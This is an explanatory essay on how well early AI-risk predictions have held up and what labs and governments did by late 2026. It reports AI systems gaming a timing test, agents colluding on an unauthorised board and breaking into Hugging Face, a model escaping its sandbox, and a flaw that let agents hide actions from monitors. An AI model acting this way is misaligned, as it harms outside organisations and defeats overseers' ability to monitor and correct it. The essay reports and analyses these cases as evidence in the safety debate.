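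Waiting does little to show who was right. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%. Suppose the figure is exactly 10%, spread evenly over the decade, and a sceptic says 0.1%. The chance of three years without catastrophe would be 97% if the 10% figure is right and 99.97% if the sceptic's is. Someone who initially thought both estimates equally likely to be right would then favour the sceptic's by only about 51 to 49, and after ten such years by about 53 to 47.

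An AI catastrophe would show that the minority was right, but there might be nobody left to record it. Anyone who checks the historical record will find that humanity has not gone extinct, whether the risk was large or small. A permanent loss of control could leave survivors who knew the minority had been right, but they could do little about it.

People also disagree about what would count as a catastrophe. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 post about Yudkowsky's long debate with the economist Robin Hanson, puts Hanson's estimate of the chance of AI doom at under 1% and Yudkowsky's at over 99%. A commenter objects that some people would welcome a future in which AI replaces humans and spreads to the stars, while others would call it doom. Part of the gap between the two estimates may therefore come from different definitions of doom.

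### A scorecard for the smaller claims

The advocates and their critics also made many claims about how AI would develop, and some can be checked. Two records from before 2014 are specific enough to be useful. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), in *Phone conversation, 5/10/11*, argued about what the first very capable systems would look like. Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, spent some 700 pages arguing about whether one AI could improve itself fast enough to leave everyone else behind, an event they called "FOOM".

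*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* goes through that second record and asks, for each disagreement, whose readers would have been more surprised by what happened next. The test is sensible, but the author admits to having skimmed parts of the book and may have missed some predictions.

In the table, confidence means how firmly the evidence up to October 2026 supports the verdict.

| Claim | Date | Source | Outcome so far | Confidence |
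|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI might arrive within decades, so people should plan for it | 2010 | Yudkowsky and colleagues | Largely borne out | High |
| A powerful system may follow the goal it was given in ways its makers did not intend | 2011 | Tallinn, in Karnofsky and Tallinn | Borne out on a small scale | High |
| Competition will push developers to take risks | 2011 | Tallinn, in Karnofsky and Tallinn | Partly borne out | Medium |
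| A simple added program can turn a tool into an agent | 2011 | Tallinn, in Karnofsky and Tallinn | Borne out | High |
| People will not let software act until they are very confident that it is safe | 2011 | Karnofsky, in Karnofsky and Tallinn | Wrong | High |
| Company research may change how people think about intelligent systems | 2011 | Amodei, in Karnofsky and Tallinn | Borne out | High |
| AI will arrive before computer emulations of human brains | 2008–13 | Yudkowsky, in Hanson and Yudkowsky | Very likely right | High |
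| Clever algorithms matter much more than computing power | 2008–13 | Yudkowsky, in Hanson and Yudkowsky | Wrong so far | High |
| A small team can write a program that rewrites itself into a superintelligence | 2006–11 | Singularity Institute, in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* | Unsupported | Medium |
| AI will leap far ahead of people within weeks or hours | 2008–13 | Yudkowsky, in Hanson and Yudkowsky | Not seen, and not fully tested | Low |

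Counting the rows would be a poor way to choose a winner, because some of these claims matter far more than others in judging the danger, and the advocates also made many predictions too vague to include. One reader of *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* compared the skill of writing things that later look like correct predictions to astrology.

### Capable machines, badly aimed goals and a race

The advocates were right that very capable AI could arrive within decades. By September 2026, the Los Angeles Times was reporting that AI systems were solving mathematical problems that had been open for decades and helping scientists design new viruses. The systems still make mistakes, and people disagree about whether any has reached human level.

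The advocates can't claim much credit for this forecast, because the typical researcher Alexander Kruel questioned in 2011 also thought there was an even chance of human-level AI by 2035. In June 2011 Jaan Tallinn told Holden Karnofsky that AGI had at least a 10% chance of arriving within two decades. Karnofsky, who was arguing against him, replied that this didn't sound unreasonable. The advocates differed from these people mainly in worrying more about what would happen after such AI arrived.

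Their claim about badly aimed goals was more distinctive. AI developers usually can't measure what people really want, so they train systems by rewarding something measurable instead, such as passing a test. Training then strengthens whatever behaviour raises the score, including cheating. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that an OpenAI model asked to make programs run faster sometimes tampered with the code that timed them. When METR asked whether the user would have wanted this, the model answered no.

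A much larger case followed in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that nobody had authorised. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked.

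The OpenAI-Hugging Face incident is good evidence that capable systems can pursue a high score well beyond the limits their makers intended, and that many copies can work together to do it. It also shows a weakness in human oversight. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the attack ran from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI only worked out on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

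The incident does not show that the agents wanted power for its own sake or meant to harm anybody. They were taking a hacking test, so breaking into computers was close to what OpenAI had asked of them. People also contained them afterwards, so the attack is weak evidence about whether a more capable system would accept being switched off.

Anthropic had the same problem as OpenAI. Later that July, Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic's models had broken into three real organisations during tests going back to April (*Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). Anthropic had set up those tests incorrectly, so human error was partly to blame. The Los Angeles Times reports that research has found AI systems tend to seek power, gather resources and avoid shutdown, as the theory of instrumental convergence predicts. However, much of that research puts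 models in artificial situations designed to elicit this behaviour.

The evidence on competition is more mixed. Tallinn predicted in 2011 that rival groups would be under "enormous strategic pressure" to make their systems as powerful as possible, and Karnofsky agreed. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon accused both of his former employers, OpenAI and Anthropic, of racing recklessly. The Los Angeles Times reports that some industry leaders oppose guardrails because they want the United States to control the most powerful models, so the pressure affects countries as well as companies. But OpenAI temporarily stopped training a powerful model after the attack, so a leading developer can pause when it is frightened or embarrassed enough. Tallinn also expected rivals to sabotage each other's systems, but there is little public evidence of that.

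### The brain in the basement

The advocates did much worse when they predicted how capable AI would be built. In 2006 the Singularity Institute was asking for money on its website to create a "seed AI", a program that would repeatedly improve its own code. Yudkowsky thought that about ten deep insights, or perhaps only one or two important ones, might be enough to take AI from below human ability to above it. He also roughly estimated that a mind as clever as a person's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or possibly 1996.

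The progress of the following years came largely from using far more computing power. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* dates the change to 2012, when the makers of AlexNet, an image-recognition program, used graphics chips to train a much larger neural network. From then until 2020, the computing power used for the largest training runs doubled roughly every six months. Hanson had expected AI to advance when hardware became cheap enough to "implement old methods more vigorously", which fairly describes what happened.

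Hanson was also right about how easily improvements would spread. Yudkowsky thought AI systems would be built so differently that they could hardly share what they had learned. Developers have since settled mostly on one design, the transformer, and an improvement to it can help with speech, images and text. Developers can also combine two versions of some image generators by averaging the numbers inside them.

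Yudkowsky won other arguments. Hanson saw promise in Cyc, a project to type common sense into a computer one fact at a time, but Yudkowsky thought it almost worthless. Hanson also thought emulations of human brains were slightly more likely to arrive first. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* notes that machine learning has advanced much faster than brain uploading, which makes Hanson's scenario look less likely.

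Yudkowsky and Hanson can each claim some support on one large question, whether AI needs the knowledge people have accumulated. Yudkowsky thought a good enough design could do without most of it, while Hanson thought it was essential. In 2017 AlphaGo Zero became superhuman at the board game Go without studying any human games, and Yudkowsky said the result favored his side. The evidence from more complicated video games is mixed. OpenAI's program for Dota 2 also learned by playing against itself, while DeepMind's program for StarCraft II started from recordings of human games. But developers train language models on a large share of everything people have written, which supports Hanson. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* concludes that Hanson's overall record was a little better. Some readers disagreed, and one suspected that Hanson would not accept the post's account of his predictions.

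These errors matter to the case for catastrophe. If powerful AI needs warehouses of expensive chips, a small group can't easily build it in secret, and governments have something to inspect. Several developers are also likely to build similarly capable systems at about the same time, which makes it harder for one machine to take over before anybody can respond. And if progress depends on companies with billions of dollars, the Singularity Institute was never likely to build a safe superintelligence first.

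None of this means AI is safe, and someone can reject Yudkowsky's account of the speed of change while still sharing much of his fear. Astral Codex Ten describes Paul Christiano as Hanson's successor in arguing for gradual change, yet Christiano was among those who warned in September 2026 of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

Yudkowsky's prediction of a sudden jump remains untested. He expected the jump to come once an AI could do the work of improving AI. Until recently people did nearly all of that work, so steady progress up to now is only modest evidence against him. If the leading companies are close to automating AI research, as the *Pacing the Frontier* letter suggested, a much better test could come soon.

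### The 2011 conversation, fifteen years later

On Karnofsky's phone call with Tallinn, Dario Amodei suggested that "Google or Facebook or someone in that area" might soon produce insights that changed people's view of intelligent systems, and wondered whether the institute's work would still be relevant afterwards. Tallinn doubted that such companies would do this, except perhaps Google, and said he would look to neuroscientists and AGI start-ups instead.

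Amodei was right about the research. Google's researchers introduced the transformer in 2017, and the systems that followed looked very little like a program with a goal written into its code. Tallinn was wrong to discount large companies, though he rightly made exceptions for Google and the start-ups. DeepMind, OpenAI and Amodei's company, Anthropic, all began as small firms trying to build very general AI. Neuroscientists have contributed much less than he hoped.

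Company research made much of MIRI's proposed solution irrelevant, as Karnofsky had also expected, but it is harder to say whether it overturned the institute's whole framework. MIRI has largely given up its mathematical research programme and now spends most of its effort on public persuasion. But the companies whose work displaced that programme now employ people to study how to control advanced AI, which was MIRI's original question.

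Karnofsky's own prediction came true at first and then failed. He expected AGI to be a tool like Google Maps. ChatGPT worked much like this when OpenAI released it in 2022, since it only answered questions. The Los Angeles Times reports that by 2026 people were using AI agents to answer their emails, make sales calls and negotiate contracts.

Karnofsky had argued that this wouldn't happen too soon, because people would connect such a program to something that could act only once they were "very confident in the safety of doing so". But programmers were building agents from GPT-4 within weeks of its release in March 2023. Their method was close to the one Tallinn had described, a simple loop that prompts the model for the next step, carries it out, and repeats.

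Karnofsky also made the less obvious mistake of thinking that people would have to "fundamentally understand and formalize" what intelligence is before they could build a general intelligence. He thought trial and error would not work because it would need a perfect simulation of the whole world. Developers got round both problems by training networks to predict text that people had already written, and then rewarding good answers. They still don't understand very well what happens inside the networks.

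Developers can't read the workings of their systems in the way Karnofsky assumed they would, which weakens his case for the safety of tools. He had sketched his program in a few lines of code and asked Tallinn which part could be dangerous. Tallinn named the function that predicted the results of each action. Karnofsky saw no reason to worry about a straightforward calculation that people understood. But nobody has built that calculation, and developers use a very large network to make the predictions instead.

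### Do language models refute the early argument?

Yudkowsky once illustrated the danger with a story about wishes. Your mother is trapped in a burning building, and you ask a machine to get her far away from its centre. The machine throws her out. You also wanted her alive and unhurt, but you didn't say so, and a complete list of what you wanted would be extremely long. In a 2017 talk, Nate Soares made a similar point using Disney's *Fantasia*, which he called "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go. Mickey Mouse tells an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron, and it floods the room.

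Current language models don't behave like that broom. If someone asks one how to rescue a mother from a fire, it suggests ways to get her out alive, even if the question doesn't specify that she should survive. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) argued that MIRI should therefore admit that the problem looks easier than it used to.

Barnett separated three things that people often confuse: whether an AI understands what humans value, whether it gives people a usable way to tell good outcomes from bad ones, which he called solving the value identification problem, and whether it cares about bringing the good outcomes about. He argued, about the second, that MIRI had written for years as if it would be hard to specify what people want, and that anyone could now ask GPT-4 whether an outcome was good and get an answer about as sensible as an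 ordinary person's. He agreed that MIRI had always expected a superintelligence to understand human values, and he did not claim that GPT-4 cared about them.

Yudkowsky replied that Barnett had misread the argument. He said he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people would approve of. In his argument, the complexity of human values mattered because a developer has to get those values into the machine's own preferences, and complex values are harder to instill than simple ones. A model's ability to describe human values doesn't show that training has instilled them.

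Another defender of MIRI in the same discussion compared GPT-4 to a stranger on the telephone. The defender argued that a programmer could easily write an AI that calls a random number and asks whoever answers what is good, but nobody would think this solved the problem. Others objected that a stranger is slow and knows nothing about the decision, while a language model could be built into the system and have access to all of the system's information.

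MIRI's own publications partly support each side. Its 2017 research agenda, which Barnett quotes, says that a system that can work out what its makers intended must also be built to pursue it. People, for example, know that evolution "intended" sex for reproduction, and they use contraceptives anyway. MIRI therefore drew the distinction between knowing and caring before GPT-4, not as an excuse afterward. But the same agenda treats writing down people's intentions as a serious difficulty, and Soares's talk presents choosing the right objective as one of two major tasks.

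Barnett seems right about the history. MIRI worried about both tasks, and one of them has become much easier. A colleague of Yudkowsky's conceded that neither of them had expected AI to handle language this well so early. The stories about genies and brooms persuaded readers partly by making machines look incapable of common sense, and anyone persuaded for that reason should now be less worried.

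As he says himself, his critique does not address the more important task. The model that tampered with METR's timer is a small, clear example of a system that can identify what people want but does something else, since it could state that users would not want the tampering.

Both sides still lack a good way to tell what a model cares about. One commenter asked how anybody could know that GPT-4 only predicts human preferences and doesn't share them, since nobody can yet read its motives from its internal workings. Another suggested that current models do care somewhat about people's wishes, and that the question is whether they still will when they are much more powerful. He said he would be more optimistic if developers could make models that users can't trick into misbehaving, without extra filters, which people could at least test.

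Yudkowsky drew the opposite lesson from deep learning. He considered its success a large step backwards because it produces systems that their makers don't understand.

### What the best sceptics say now

#### Growth runs into limits

The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, grants that machines may reach human intelligence but argues that they won't quickly go far beyond it. He begins with how much growth the early argument needs. If intelligence doubled every two years, it would grow a thousandfold in 20 years. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in seven and a half months, grows a thousandfold in just under 18 months, and becomes infinite at 18 months.

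That model assumes that

rate of improvement = effort applied ÷ difficulty of improving further.

If a system that is twice as intelligent can apply twice as much effort to improving itself, and the difficulty stays the same, its intelligence grows exponentially. To get an explosion, Bostrom also assumes that each improvement makes the next one easier.

Thorstad thinks research usually works the other way. Scientists find the easy ideas first, leaving the harder ones for later. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research led to more than 40 approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it led to fewer than one. Between 1971 and 2014, chipmakers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, but they had to spend far more on researchers and equipment to do it because research productivity fell eighteenfold.

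Bottlenecks would limit progress further. If a tenth of a process can't speed up, the whole process can become at most ten times faster, however fast the rest runs. New chips need mines, factories and power stations, which even a brilliant machine could not build overnight. Thorstad also warns against extending a growth curve indefinitely. In 1960, researchers fitted a curve to the growth of the world's population, which implied that the population would become infinite in 2026.

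His claim that machine intelligence improves slowly even when hardware improves quickly has held up less well. He observed that exponential growth in computing power had brought only steady gains in chess, weather forecasting and similar tasks, and he invited believers to produce a measure that showed exponential improvement. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) provided one. It measured tasks by how long they take a skilled person, and found that the length of task AI systems could complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019. But developers achieved this with rapidly growing budgets, so it isn't evidence that AI can drive such growth by itself.

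Someone who accepts Thorstad's argument can still fear a catastrophe, but has more to explain. Slower growth gives rivals and governments time to react. Less powerful machines would be less able to disempower everyone, and he points out that even the deliberate misuse of every nuclear weapon would probably not cause human extinction. He adds that a distant danger is less urgent, because safety work done now may not fit future machines. This last point has weakened as researchers have come to expect such machines sooner, but the points about reaction time and less powerful machines still need an answer.

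#### AI as an ordinary technology

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), comparing AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. Inventing a method, turning it into useful products and getting people to reorganise their work around them are separate steps, and the later ones are slow. Hospitals and banks have strong reasons to be careful, and regulators often require them to be.

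Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power. They argue that an intelligent system can do only what people give it the means to do, and that people can limit this in many ways, including audits, monitoring and restricted access. They think a machine foolish enough to turn the Earth into paperclips would fail at smaller jobs long before anyone trusted it with a large one.

The last argument is strong against a machine that misunderstands its instructions but weaker against one that understands them and behaves well until it has more freedom, a possibility that Yudkowsky and colleagues had raised in 2010. The July attack also counts against the idea that slow adoption protects people, because the agents did their damage from inside the company that was testing them, and no hospital or bank had to adopt them first. Even so, the damage was limited, and people dealt with it much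 as they would any other serious computer intrusion, which is roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

#### Intelligence without ambition

Yann LeCun has two main arguments, which are independent of each other. The first is that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence, because they learn from text and lack a proper model of the physical world. If he is right, the impressive systems of 2026 are weaker evidence that superintelligence is close than they seem. The failure of language models would delay the danger but not remove it, since LeCun himself expects other methods to reach human-level intelligence eventually.

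LeCun's second argument, made with Anthony Zador in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), is that people seek dominance because evolution shaped a social species to compete, and that a machine would have no such instinct unless somebody gave it one. This is a good answer to the fear, familiar from films, that robots will turn on people out of anger. But Omohundro's argument doesn't depend on instincts. He argued that almost any task gives a machine a reason to avoid shutdown. LeCun replies that engineers can design objectives and safeguards to prevent this, and can correct mistakes as they go, as they did with jet engines. He and the early advocates have disagreed from the start about whether people will always get the chance to correct a mistake.

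### How good were earlier forecasts?

People who have been right about AI so far might deserve more trust about what comes next. The best test of this is the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, in which superforecasters and experts also predicted near-term events. By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*. The questions covered renewable energy, nuclear weapons and bioweapons as well as AI.

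The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall. On AI, both groups underestimated how likely rapid progress was, but the superforecasters, who had the best general forecasting records, did so by more. They had given an average probability of 9.7% to the progress that actually happened, while experts had given it 24.6%, according to Longterm Wiki, a reference site that summarises the results.

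The experts had also given a higher chance of extinction from AI by 2100, with a median of 3% compared with the superforecasters' 0.38%. The results give some reason to move towards the experts' figure, because someone who underestimates how fast AI improves may also underestimate how soon it becomes dangerous, but they don't establish that the experts' figure is more accurate.

But the chance of extinction depends on whether extremely powerful AI arrives and whether it destroys humanity if it does. Progress on tests is evidence mainly about the first. Suppose a superforecaster sees the results and decides that such AI is twice as likely to arrive this century as she had thought. If she changes nothing else, her estimate of extinction rises from 0.38% to 0.76%, still only about a quarter of the experts' figure. Most of the remaining disagreement would have to be about what the AI would do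 and whether people could stop it, and a mathematics test provides very little evidence about either.

Superforecasters also earned their reputation on questions that come up often and resolve quickly, such as elections. On those questions, they can learn from their mistakes and look up how often similar things have happened. Nobody, including the experts, has had that kind of practice with human extinction.

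The older debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky is another reason not to treat accuracy about AI progress as a guide to the danger. In the tournament, the more worried group made better forecasts about AI. But Hanson, who puts the chance of doom below 1%, probably has a better record than Yudkowsky.

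## Did recognition change what was done?

The last step in correcting an error is to change what people do. This case fits that pattern awkwardly, because some of the first people to act on the early advocates' warning did so by founding AI companies.

### How the warning helped to start the companies

DeepMind came first. Shane Legg, one of its founders, had popularised the term AGI and won a cash prize from the Singularity Institute for his research. In 2010 he and Demis Hassabis needed money, so he took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit, a conference for believers in advanced AI. There he introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Peter Thiel, according to Millicosm's *Book Review* of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind. Thiel invested, and a LessWrong *Book review* of the same history adds that he was comfortable doing so partly because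 the bet was so contrarian, and that by late 2012 he had stopped because it had become too expensive and too mainstream. Google bought DeepMind in 2014.

Fear of Google then helped to produce OpenAI. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that he had been thinking about whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI. He thought "the answer is almost definitely not", and that if so, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The message is in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, which draws largely on Musk's lawsuit against the company. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes Musk's co-founders saying he worried that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship". By 2017 they had a similar worry about Musk, and ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* quotes their warning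 that the structure under discussion could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI".

Dario Amodei left OpenAI in December 2020, after disagreements about safety and leadership, and founded Anthropic with several former colleagues in 2021. Jaan Tallinn, who had failed to persuade Amodei and Holden Karnofsky on the phone ten years earlier, led Anthropic's first large funding round. So people who feared what others would do with AGI founded both OpenAI and Anthropic, and each new company gave the existing ones another rival.

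In a February 2023 tweet reproduced by the newsletter Smoking Robot (2023), Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else" and was "critical in the decision to start openai". Yudkowsky had been publicly attacking companies like Altman's, so the compliment was also a taunt, and the only evidence for the claim about OpenAI is Altman's word. The introduction to Thiel has better support, because Alton's *The end is nigh* also credits Yudkowsky with a role in finding DeepMind its first funder.

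### Safer, or just sooner?

Amodei argues that worried founders made AI safer. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which a careful company shows that good practices are affordable and its rivals copy them. His example is recruitment. When a candidate chooses Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. After a few candidates do this, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice.

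He also admits that although a leading company has more influence over its rivals, "being ahead also accelerates the field". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's example leads others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. He thinks the gains in safety don't make up for the faster race, because even the best current safety practice is far from good enough.

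The safeguards the founders designed have also proved fragile. In November 2015 Altman told Musk, in an email that OpenAI has since published, that the bylaws would require the board's consent to release any technology that might compromise humanity's safety. Eight years later the board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. A board that could not enforce a dismissal would have struggled to withhold a profitable product, although this dispute was not about releasing a dangerous model.

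The worried founders seem to have brought powerful AI forward by some years, not decades, though nobody can check that estimate. Even a few years matter a great deal if safety researchers needed them. Much of what the founders relied on would have existed without them. Academics in Toronto built AlexNet, Google's researchers invented the transformer, and chips were getting cheaper anyway. The founders' main contribution was a willingness to pursue AGI when it was bad for a career. Altman recalls that the goal was "cancelable" in OpenAI's early days, Fortune (2025) reports. Once language models were plainly useful, ordinary commercial motives would have been enough to drive development.

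### What governments and companies built after 2023

Recognition did produce institutions and laws.

| Date | Measure | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 to May 2024 | Safety frameworks at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Each company tests for dangerous abilities and promises safeguards, under rules it can rewrite |
| November 2023 | AI safety institutes in Britain and the United States | Government scientists test models that companies agree to share |
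| May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul | Sixteen companies promise to publish safety frameworks |
| January 2025 | First full *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by Yoshua Bengio | Scientists summarise the evidence for governments |
| August 2025 | EU rules for general-purpose AI models | Makers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce serious risks and report incidents |
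| September 2025 | California's SB 53 | Large developers must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents |
| December 2025 | New York's RAISE Act | Similar duties, from January 2027 |

Illinois has followed with its own law. These measures came before the agents' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, so they can't be reactions to it. Some also contain the early advocates' central idea. California counts a model that evades its developer's control as a possible source of catastrophe, and loss of control, which the AAAI panel had doubted in 2009, is among the risks developers must examine under the code of practice that accompanies the EU rules.

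But the American laws mostly require companies to disclose information. A developer that publishes a framework, follows it and reports its accidents may still train whatever it likes. California's governor vetoed a stronger bill in 2024. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote a framework to satisfy SB 53 that is separate from the policy it uses itself, and he suspects an unwilling company could game a required risk report without much difficulty.

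### What did not change, or changed back

Spending is the clearest case. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026, in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, that the four companies' planned capital spending was up 77% on the year before. The $205 million that Coefficient Giving has given to work on advanced AI since January 2024 would cover about two and a half hours of that spending. The companies also fund safety research themselves, but the comparison gives a fair idea of where most of the money goes.

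In February 2026, Anthropic weakened its most important promise, which was to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that under the new policy the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The reasoning is understandable, since a careful company that stops alone may hand the lead to a careless one, but every developer can make the same argument about the others. In *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,171 employees of the leading companies acknowledged that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

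The American government also reversed course. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to share their safety test results, and President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. His administration later dropped the word "safety" from its safety institute's name. By June 2026 it was worried enough about AI's hacking abilities to set up voluntary government reviews of powerful models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

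The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. Trump signed it with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord* describes four layers of control. Companies are to monitor their models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, have an outside auditor check it too, and have an independent board committee ensure that problems are fixed. Trump called the agreement "morally binding". It has no penalties, names no auditors and assigns no federal agency to supervise compliance. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice-president praised this preference for working with the companies over regulating them.

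On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allowed, to capture the technology's promise. The early advocates had spent two decades trying to get governments to take superintelligence seriously, but presumably did not want them to adopt the term to promote AI.

The accord now has some deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor and form an internal team by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. Existing law may constrain the companies more than the accord does. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the Federal Trade Commission is investigating leading AI companies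 and is likely to compel testimony and documents. Its chairman has warned that companies may use safety concerns to lobby for rules that keep competitors out.

### The pauses of 2026

Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused frontier training in August and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. In September, another research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models, had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found.

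Training resumed on 1 October, less than two weeks after the incident. OpenAI announced this on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). On 22 October, the safety groups METR and Redwood Research had described several weaknesses found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the groups it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

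In September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

Between OpenAI's two pauses, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), because AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors and the Hugging Face attack suggested what a more capable swarm might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the internet. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on standards and limits on the speed of progress, and that governments seek a wider deal that includes authoritarian states. Altman agreed that development needed to slow.

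Amodei's second essay, on 30 November, set out specific delays. Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve the abilities of later ones. Amodei wants the law to go further, including a waiting period of 60 to 90 days and regulators who can block training or release, as Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* ("Amodei calls for laws to slow frontier AI") explains. He still called a full pause "infeasible and undesirable".

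Critics thought the voluntary steps were very small. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, first compared the September plan to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 km/h to 50. After reading about the 14 days, he changed the 50 to 85. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Since America's lead over China is much shorter than that, he wants a pause followed by an international deal.

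The delay is also hard to verify. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date and nobody will see training begin. In October, the company's share prospectus had already mentioned a delay of more than a month as a risk to investors. Anthropic then released new models on 9 November and went public ten days later, raising $81.3 billion, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Tech Trenches accepts that some delay probably happened, because a false statement in a prospectus is legally dangerous. Embedded evaluators are supposed to verify such claims, but Mowshowitz reports that companies have not given them the full access the companies promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

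Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own plan on the day of Amodei's second essay. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argue for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold, and that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. OpenAI proposes setting the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* ("OpenAI proposes limiting how far AI can surpass people") finds that the plan gives governments no specific role and leaves open who would check compliance and where the first limit should be. OpenAI's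 chief scientist concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies.

### Arguments or accidents?

To tell whether recognition mattered, we would need to know how the same companies and governments would have behaved if nobody had made the early argument. The order of events provides some evidence.

Believing in a large risk was not enough to make Amodei slow down. In 2023 he put the chance of a catastrophe at 10–25% but did not support a pause. He says a pause then "made little sense" because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. That is a reasonable answer, though also a convenient one for a company that was trying to catch up with OpenAI. In 2026 he wanted to slow down, and he says events of the past few months changed his mind.

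The argument is even less necessary to explain OpenAI's pauses, since almost any firm whose product broke into another company's computers would stop and look for the fault. But the argument probably affected what happened next. METR grew out of a research centre founded by the safety researcher Paul Christiano, so investigators who knew what to look for were available when OpenAI needed them. People who had never heard of instrumental convergence might have treated the attack as an ordinary security failure, fixed it and carried on.

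If companies slow down mainly after accidents, safety depends on people being able to survive and learn from the first serious one. The last step in the early advocates' argument was that they might not be able to. Better evidence of recognition would therefore be a developer accepting a real loss before anything has gone wrong. OpenAI came close when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra over a test result, but it did so after a summer of embarrassing incidents and under federal government scrutiny.

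Anthropic may offer an earlier case, from before the Hugging Face attack. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026 and had probably given up much of a several-month lead. If his account is accurate, a company founded by worried people gave up something valuable without an accident of that size to force it. It began holding the model back in the same month that it withdrew its promise to pause.

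## How often are contrarian minorities right, and how can an outsider tell?

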